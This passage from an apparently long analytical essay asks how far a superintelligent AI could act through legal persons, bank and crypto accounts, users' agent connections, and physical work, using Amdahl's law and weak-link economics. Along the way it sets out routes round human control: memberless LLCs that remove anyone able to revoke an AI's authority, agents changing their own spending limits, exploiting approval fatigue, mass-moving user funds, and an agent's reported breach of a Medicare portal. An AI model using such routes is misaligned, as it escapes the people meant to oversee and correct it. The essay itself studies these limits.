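An AI might get past identity checks by forgery. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crime unit warned that criminals were doing this with AI-generated pictures and documents. An AI could do it on a large scale, but each false account would give a bank another chance to discover the scheme.

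The checks are much weaker once an account is open. Banks look for unusual payments, but they can't easily tell whether a company's treasurer or the treasurer's AI chose the payee. So identity rules make it hard for an AI to open its own account but do little to stop it from using one that someone has given it.

### States that rule out AI personhood

Some American states have written into law that an AI cannot be a legal person. Idaho did so in 2022 and North Dakota in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023). Utah's law took effect in May 2024. The Utah Code's chapter *Legal Personhood* (2024) prohibits courts, the legislature and rule-making bodies from granting AI legal personhood or recognising it, whether the kind an individual has or the kind a company has. The same ban applies to plants, land and the weather.

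Tennessee became the fourth state in April 2026, with a law that excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the word "person" in the state's code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The sponsors' reasons included companies naming robots as chief executives and attempts to put chatbots on ballots (Tennessee House GOP, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026).

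Newer bills are more specific. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* describes proposals in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin that would prevent an AI from marrying, owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm. Many such bills stall. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but in June the state had very little AI law, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). In November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that Ohio's legislature would probably run out of time to pass AI regulations.

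The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) calls these laws premature, but it goes too far in arguing that each one permanently closes the question of AI personhood. A later legislature can normally repeal an ordinary law. For now the laws change very little, since no state recognised AI as a person before they passed. They might matter more if AIs became useful enough that businesses wanted to deal with them directly, because supporters of AI personhood would first have to get them repealed.

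None of the four laws stops a company from doing what an AI recommends. LegiPlex, another bill tracker, points out that Tennessee's definition of a person still includes corporations. An AI could therefore seek legal standing in Tennessee through a corporation.

### A company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American company law already allows software to have something close to personhood. His essay, *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, is about the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible form of business whose owners are called members. The method has four steps:

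1. Someone forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. They adopt an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. They transfer the program to the company, perhaps with some money.
4. They resign, which leaves the company with no members.

If the company survives the last step, it is a legal person that can own property, sign leases and sue. The program, which is not a legal person, then makes the company's decisions, and nobody else owns the company.

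The argument depends on whether an LLC can exist without members. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without any. Bayern replies that this rule is only a default, because it is not on the act's list of rules that an operating agreement may not change.

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), the lawyer Matthew Scherer argues that the statutes do not support this reading and that courts would be unlikely to accept it. His prediction seems the safer one. An operating agreement is normally made among members, and a judge might well doubt that it could outlast all of them, especially if the result was a kind of personhood that no legislature had voted for. But no court seems to have ruled on such a company, and a judge who read the statutes literally could side with Bayern.

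Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, agrees with Bayern and finds the conclusion alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argues that companies run by software would be well suited to crime, because nobody can imprison a program. One such company could also set up others and put programs in charge of them. He doubts that states would close the loophole, since they compete to attract company registrations.

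Both sides may be giving the last step too much weight, at least for renting a workshop. An LLC with one member who never interferes is legal and can do everything Bayern's company can. It can also open a bank account more easily, because it has an owner to name on the forms. A company with no members would still have to find an individual to name as running it.

Having no member matters more when something goes wrong. A member can replace the program, sell the company's property or close the business, however long they have left it alone. Without a member, only a court or the state can do these things. Bayern's method would therefore add little to what an AI could do at first, but it would remove the person best placed to take back the AI's authority.

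### Wallets and proof of being human

Cryptocurrency lets people and programs hold money without a bank. A wallet is essentially a secret key, a very large random number, and anyone who knows it can spend the coins attached to it. A program can generate a key in a fraction of a second without an identity check, so a million copies of an AI could soon have a million wallets.

In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to a chatbot called Truth Terminal after talking to it online. Admirers later created a joke cryptocurrency that it promoted, and the chatbot's holdings were soon worth more than $1 million on paper. But Andy Ayrey, who made the chatbot, managed the wallet, so the money was the chatbot's only in the sense that he treated it that way.

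A wallet would help with only one step of renting the workshop, the deposit, and only if the landlord accepted cryptocurrency. Exchanges that turn coins into dollars generally have to identify their customers. The companies that issue the main dollar-linked coins can freeze them. Whoever runs the computer that stores the key may be able to copy it and take the coins, and the AI could not sue. Wallets are more useful for buying things online, including computing power, because some web hosts accept cryptocurrency without asking for a name. The computing power would help an AI run more copies of itself.

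Proof-of-personhood schemes are meant to let people show that they are human without necessarily revealing who they are. The best known, World (formerly Worldcoin), scans people's irises so that each person can register only once. It had verified more than 12 million people by mid-2025. *Personhood credentials*, a 2024 paper by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, proposes that issuers such as governments give each person one credential, which websites could check without being able to track its holder.

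If such credentials became common, an AI would not qualify for any, however many minds it equalled or copies it ran, because they would go only to people, one each. It could try to buy them from people, as sellers were reportedly offering Worldcoin accounts for about $30 each in 2023. A million would cost $30 million at that price, but an order that large would push the price up and attract attention.

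These schemes also can't show who is making the decisions. Someone can prove they are human and then let an AI use the account, which may be legitimate. Millions of people have started letting AIs use their ordinary accounts.

### Borrowing a user's accounts

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). On 2 December, OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, became available to subscribers paying $20 a month. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that a Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user connects. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI's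 answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*.

Meta's AI agent, Muse, relies almost entirely on its user's standing. It can use bank accounts that people already have and choose to link, according to *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse* (McGuirk, 2026). When it shops, it pays through a service run by the payments company Stripe. More than a million businesses accept the user's saved payment method directly, and for other businesses Stripe issues a single-use card number for each purchase. The user approves the total each time, and Muse never sees the underlying card details.

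Other limits are built into the system around the agent. Meta runs separate software called Sentinel, which allows an action, blocks it or asks the user. Users can restrict permission to one task, one service, one transaction or a period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa, which is working with OpenAI on payments, also plans spending limits and lists of approved shops. Banks worry that customers will let an agent buy something and then deny having authorised it.

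How well these limits work depends on the people and software that enforce them. Techlicious reports that users of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code approved 93% of its requests for permission, and that Anthropic has warned of "approval fatigue". The figure suggests that many people stop reading the requests carefully, although most requests were probably reasonable and people may approve harmful ones less often. A spending limit is also weak if the agent can change it. Anthropic's *Privacy.com* page describes a connection that lets Claude create payment cards on a user's account and adjust the cards' spending limits.

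### Access without authority

An agent's technical access can be wider than its authority. If a user connects an email account so that an agent can find one receipt, the agent can also read everything else in the account. OpenAI's settings for connected apps control how ChatGPT uses an account, but OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* states that they don't change what the outside service permits.

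A proposal that Fortune (2026) published in August would attach a signed record of the user's instructions to each task. A shop would check the record before taking payment, so an agent told not to buy anything could not complete a purchase even if it had access to the user's card. This would work only if shops adopted it, and some would have little reason to turn down a sale.

Some businesses may refuse to deal with agents at all. The restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use them, according to Axios. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent that entered customers' Amazon accounts. The customers had given permission, but Amazon argued that it had not. If that argument succeeds widely, an agent will be able to act on a user's behalf only with businesses that accept it.

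Agents have also entered systems without authorization, as when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Such access can let an AI copy or damage things, but it gives the AI no right to keep what it takes. For example, an AI might use a stolen password to buy a building with money from someone else's bank account, but the bank could try to recover the money and a court could undo the sale.

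### What ten million connections add up to

A model that acts for 10 million people doesn't, for most purposes, have the standing of 10 million people. Suppose each of them lets their agent spend up to $50 without asking, which is more freedom than Muse gives. The agents could spend $500 million in total, but no single purchase could exceed $50, so none of them could pay a $3,000 deposit on a workshop.

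To pay it, an AI would have to combine money from at least 60 users. Without their consent this would be theft, and each user's bank statement would show the missing $50. Muse's design makes such pooling even harder. Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that each user's agent runs on its own isolated virtual machine and cannot reach the others. Meta also says that every action leaves an audit trail.

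The AI can combine its connections more easily when it needs many people to do the same small thing, because nobody has to pool anything. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. Ten million agents could match that by each moving $4,200 out of the same bank, and a smaller bank would fail after far fewer withdrawals. Muse's users don't all have accounts at one bank, and they would have to agree to the transfers, but an agent that told them their savings were at risk might persuade a lot of them.

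Public opinion is another example. In 2017 the US telecommunications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and many used real people's names without permission. Letters that agents sent from real people's accounts, with the owners' vague consent, would be much harder to dismiss. But they wouldn't be votes, and officials might soon learn to ignore them.

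The connections are also easy to cut. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* notes that users can disconnect services at any time. Meta could presumably suspend all 10 million agents at once, or a court could order it to. No government could take away the bank accounts, jobs and votes of 10 million people so quickly. But cutting a connection only stops future actions. It doesn't recall a sent email or return a completed payment, and a user who disconnects Muse after it has signed them up for a year's lease still owes the rent.

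## How far better thinking makes up for slow physical work

An AI that thought like a million people might need far fewer than a million robots, helpers and accounts to do what those people could, because better thinking reduces the physical work needed. With good planning, one van can do a job that would otherwise take three, and an engineer who understands bridges doesn't have to build several to find out which designs would stand. But some physical work remains however good the thinking is.

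### What a thousandfold speedup is worth

Suppose a share *s* of a project's time goes on physical work, including travel and waiting for results, and the rest goes on thinking. If thinking becomes *k* times faster and nothing else changes, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. If physical work takes 30% of a project's original time (*s* = 0.3) and thinking becomes 1,000 times faster (*k* = 1,000), the project runs about 3.3 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would hardly improve on that, because the physical work would still take just as long. If better planning also halves the physical work, the project runs about 6.6 times faster.

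| Physical share of the time | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | 1,000 times faster, and half the physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 167 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 20 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

An AI can use the same saving to finish sooner or to manage with fewer workers. Suppose a million people spend 30% of their time on a project's physical work, and an AI takes over all the thinking. If they all then do physical work full time, they finish in 30% of the original time. If the deadline stays the same, 300,000 of them are enough, or 150,000 once better planning has halved the physical work. An AI with 150,000 workers could therefore match a million people on this project, as long as the work divides neatly and any worker can do any part of it.

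Planning saves much less when the job is to be in a particular place. The delivery company UPS has reported that its route-planning software saves about 100 million miles a year. Spread over some 55,000 routes, that is about seven miles a day for each driver, who still has to stop at every address. Once a route is as short as possible, a superintelligence couldn't shorten it further. It might put lockers on street corners so that drivers made fewer stops, but someone would have to install them.

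### Amodei's slow world

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei discusses what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and what it could achieve. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that extra intelligence would add very little.

He borrows the economists' notion of marginal returns, meaning what a little more of one thing adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from another pilot. Amodei wants people to ask about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, and he lists five things that might hold a project back once intelligence is plentiful:

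| What holds the project back | Example | What more thinking could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at their own pace | Find tests that don't need live animals |
| Missing data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few results to choose between them | Help build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Complexity | Chaotic systems are unpredictable beyond a certain point | Very little |
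| Human constraints | Laws on drug trials, people's habits, governments | Improve the trial system, or make trials less necessary |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

The human constraints depend on what the AI is willing to do. Amodei has in mind an AI that wouldn't break laws or hurt people. An AI willing to do both could skip some of the waiting, but people would then try to stop it.

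Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first, and then less as AI finds ways round them. In biology, where he used to work, he guesses that AI could make the most important discoveries come at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. One of his reasons is that such discoveries often come later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This suggests that a shortage of good ideas delayed the discovery. But the vital clue is easier to pick out in hindsight, and a cleverer researcher in 1990 would still have had thousands of other curious findings to follow up.

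He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because experiments come in rounds, each designed from the results of the one before. A project that needs eight three-month rounds takes two years, even if every round contains a million experiments. More robots allow more experiments in each round, and better thinking can reduce the number of rounds, but neither shortens a round that has to wait for cells to grow.

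Some readers found this too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter doubts that anyone can be confident a bottleneck is unavoidable when AIs could put more thought into it than civilisation has ever put into any topic. Another guesses that humanlike robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold compared with working through people. Neither gives evidence about a particular bottleneck, but the first comment is a fair reason not to assume that today's methods are permanent.

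Amodei answers, in a footnote that the discussion quotes, that AI will probably go on to build smarter AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because other things will be in short supply.

### Kelly and "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, had given a more sceptical version of this argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on his website, The Technium. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about everything ever published, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet and the experiments to get it take days, months or years. He adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

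Kelly accepts that an AI could narrow down the options by running its experiments as simulations, but says a simulation is faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out. Researchers then have to check against reality that they left out the right things. A model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body does.

That last claim matters less than it seems, because a useful model rarely needs to include every molecule. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead while ignoring nearly everything about the Moon except its mass and motion. Kelly's point about checking models against reality is stronger. Astronomers know what they can ignore because people have observed the sky for thousands of years, and a new drug has no comparable record of observation.

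Kelly and Amodei agree more than their tone suggests. Both expect AI to speed up science a great deal, both think experiments set a minimum time, and both use the example of physicists without a collider. Kelly treats that example as settling the argument, but Amodei adds that a superintelligence might help people build a collider sooner.

### Whether the physical share is fixed

Several of the disagreements about speed are disagreements about *s*. Yudkowsky's guess that a thousandfold speedup would make AI research 50 times as fast implies that only about 2% of the work is physical. Amodei's guess of a tenfold gain in biology implies that physical work, after savings from better planning, would take at most a tenth of the time the whole job takes now. Kelly gives no figure, but in his examples experiments take nearly all the time.

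People who expect slow progress tend to measure *s* today and assume it will stay roughly the same. Those who expect fast progress treat *s* as one more problem for the AI to solve. The history of container shipping offers some support for both views. In 1956, loading loose cargo onto a ship by hand cost about $5.83 a ton. Loading the first modern container ship, which sailed that year, cost about 16 cents a ton. One fairly simple idea had removed nearly all the manual lifting. But ports then had to buy cranes and rebuild their docks, shipping lines had to agree on the size of the boxes, and dockers' unions fought over the jobs, so containers took well over a decade to dominate trade between rich countries. If someone had thought of the idea sooner, all of this would have happened earlier, but the ports would still have needed rebuilding.

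How long the AI has therefore matters. In its first month it would mostly have to use existing docks and laboratories, so *s* would be close to its value for people. After ten years, it might have replaced many of them with something that needs less work, if people had let it or helped.

### Experiments saved and tests that still took years

Battery research shows how much physical work prediction can save. To find out how long a battery lasts, engineers charge and drain it until it wears out, which can take months or years. In 2020 researchers at Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute looked for the best of 224 ways to charge a battery quickly. Their program learned to predict a battery's life from its first 100 charges, and used each batch of predictions to choose which methods to try next. It found good methods in 16 days, while testing all 224 to the end would have taken more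 than 500 days.

Discovery Learning, a method from 2025, goes further. Its developers, led from the University of Michigan, trained it on public data about small cylindrical batteries and then tried it on 123 large industrial ones of different designs. It predicted their average life with an error of 7.2%, and the developers estimate that it saves 98% of the time industry spends on such tests. If planning could cut all the physical work in the earlier example by 98%, the project would run about 150 times faster instead of 3.3 times. But batteries show early signs of wear, researchers already had years of records to learn from, and somebody still had to make the 123 batteries.

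Drug development is harder to speed up with better thinking. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, which treats a lung disease. The company took about 18 months to arrive at a candidate in early 2021, and it reports making fewer than 80 molecules, where drug companies often make hundreds or thousands. But the results of a 71-patient trial came out more than four years later, in June 2025, and the trial was too small to settle whether the drug works. If Insilico had done the first 18 months' work instantly, the whole process up to the trial results would have been only about a third faster.

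Patients in that trial took the drug for 12 weeks, so most of the four years went on safety tests, recruitment, approvals and other work. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and it takes many patients to detect a small benefit. A drug that worked well would need fewer. He points to the COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in about nine months, and thinks two months should have been enough. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine in two days, so even two months would have been much longer than the thinking took.

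### Weak links

Economists have recently quantified how much one slow step, which they call a weak link, limits a whole process. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models what Amodei calls the marginal returns to intelligence. In his model, a laboratory spends a third of a fixed budget on equipment and two thirds on people. If the equipment became infinitely good at everything it does, research would go 2.25 times as fast.

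The simpler formula above would give only 1.5 because it leaves out the money saved. Once some tasks cost nothing, the laboratory can spend 50% more on the slow ones, which gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. An AI that does the thinking for free could use the savings to hire more workers. But this helps only with work that goes faster when more money is spent on it, and some steps, such as waiting for cells to divide, do not.

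A larger gain requires machines to take over the tasks that people do. If they do those infinitely well too, the model gives these upper limits:

| Share of people's research tasks that machines take over | Research goes faster by at most |
|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 80% | 56 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Benjamin Jones concludes that a country of geniuses could not speed up a field tenfold if more than half of the field's human research tasks had to happen outside a computer. Mathematics and software could gain enormously, while drug development or particle physics might gain modestly. These limits may be too high, because they assume that microscopes and telescopes also become infinitely good. If AI took over no human tasks and could improve only half of what the laboratory's equipment does, the gain would be 1.44 times, compared with 2.25 times if it could improve everything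 the equipment does.

The model depends on how much a shortage in one task holds back the rest. Jones takes this from an earlier estimate he made with Mohammad Ahmadpoor across hundreds of research fields, in which the typical field behaved much as Amdahl's law would predict. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, also expect large differences between fields, such as between biology, which has plenty of data, and physics, which has few unexplained results to work on.

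Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford apply the same idea to the whole economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), a preliminary draft, they suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at all the work people do by thinking, which they take to be a third of American output. If that work makes up a share *c* of the economy, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *c*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

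where *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With their preferred value of 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. Even infinitely good machines for 95% of all tasks would raise it only about 3.6 times. But these results are very sensitive to *σ*. At 0.5, free thinking would raise output by half, and at 0.75 it would more than triple it. The calculation also leaves everyone else's work unchanged, although the office workers whose jobs had gone could do some of it.

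Jones and Tonetti's projections of growth over time differ even more. If AI continues the past pattern of automation across American business, incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be otherwise. If every machine improves as quickly as computers have, growth reaches nearly 10% a year by 2040, and then becomes explosive unless some essential tasks always need people. The historical part of their work also has a weakness, because they relied on ChatGPT to say which tasks had been automated and when.

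Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement over growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues the optimists' side. Bayesian Investor thinks weak links matter only while people are the weak links, and expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030. In this view, the economy would then run into other limits, such as energy, but could grow by at least 30% a year by 2040. This is one investor's opinion, and in November 2026 the leading models still scored zero for physical manipulation in tests based on real jobs. But the post identifies an observable change that would have to happen for Jones and Tonetti's slower projection to fail, namely robots matching people at general labour.

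Weak links could also help explain why more thinkers don't always bring faster growth. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* reports that inventors' share of the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth lagged.

These models describe a society that wants a bit of everything, but an AI with one aim could choose projects that need little physical work. An AI equal to a million minds could also match a million people at sabotage long before it could match them at construction. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up the dangers, because breaking one link can disable a whole chain. To run a country's food supply, an AI would need farms, lorries, warehouses and shops all working at once, but an attack on the payment system might be enough to interrupt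 that supply.

### A data centre cut off from the economy

Missing data affects what an AI can learn as well as what it can build. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that a data centre full of automated AI researchers would not turn into a general superintelligence by itself. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. His reasoning goes like this:

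1. AIs get good at what they can practise.
2. For most jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work step by step. Programming is the main exception, because the code is the work.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples.
4. Simulations don't help either, because the AIs can't tell whether a simulation is right about a job they have never done. Some of the facts, such as what customers will pay for a new product, don't exist until someone tries to sell it.

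An isolated AI would therefore keep improving its test scores without getting much better at the jobs the tests represent. Reed notes that this already happens in programming, where the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepted on one well-known test. He compares the AI's likely first day outside to playing a twelve-hour board game, for which he plans for weeks and finds his plans useless within minutes.

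If Reed is right, even a mind equal to a million people would need to fail at many real tasks before its planning saved much physical work. A simulated shop, for example, might never have revealed how badly Luna, the AI shop manager, would order stock. But his argument is about isolated systems, and the main AI companies' models already work for a huge number of customers, whose complaints and cancelled orders could supply some of the missing practice. Reed acknowledges this, and that companies could build their own factories to collect data, but he thinks both would take time and money. One reader replies that companies will start with the easy industries, and that what the models learn there may carry over to the harder ones, perhaps suddenly.

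### What ribosomes show

All of these estimates depend on physical work staying much like the work people do now. Soares's remark about ribosomes is the best reason to doubt that it will. Living things contain tiny machinery that follows instructions to build complicated structures out of ordinary materials, and that helps make more of itself without a factory or a workforce. An AI that understood this machinery well enough to design its own might need to arrange only a little physical work to get started. The machinery would then do most of the building, so the number of robots or employees the AI had would hardly matter.

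The usual reply is that ribosomes were not designed but evolved over billions of years, during which nearly all variants died out. They show that such machinery can exist, but not that a mind could design its own without a long series of failures, each of which would take time and equipment. People also needed decades of experiments to learn what they know about ribosomes.

Soares's side can answer that evolution is a terrible designer that never plans ahead, so its record shows little about how many attempts an intelligent designer would need. Birds took millions of years to evolve, but the Wright brothers tested about 200 wing shapes in a small wind tunnel in 1901 and flew a powered aeroplane two years later. Thinking removed nearly all of the trial and error, but the brothers still needed some physical tests. They built the wind tunnel because their glider produced much less lift than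 the published figures predicted, and they made hundreds of glides in 1902 before they added an engine.

A better mind would presumably have needed fewer glides. How many fewer depends on how much it could learn from existing measurements. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, suggests that a lot can be learned this way, since it has predicted more than 200 million shapes without an experiment for each one. But it learned to do this from about 170,000 shapes that scientists had worked out in laboratories over half a century. No such collection exists for a kind of machinery that nobody has built. To create one, an AI would first need laboratories, and robots or people to work in them.
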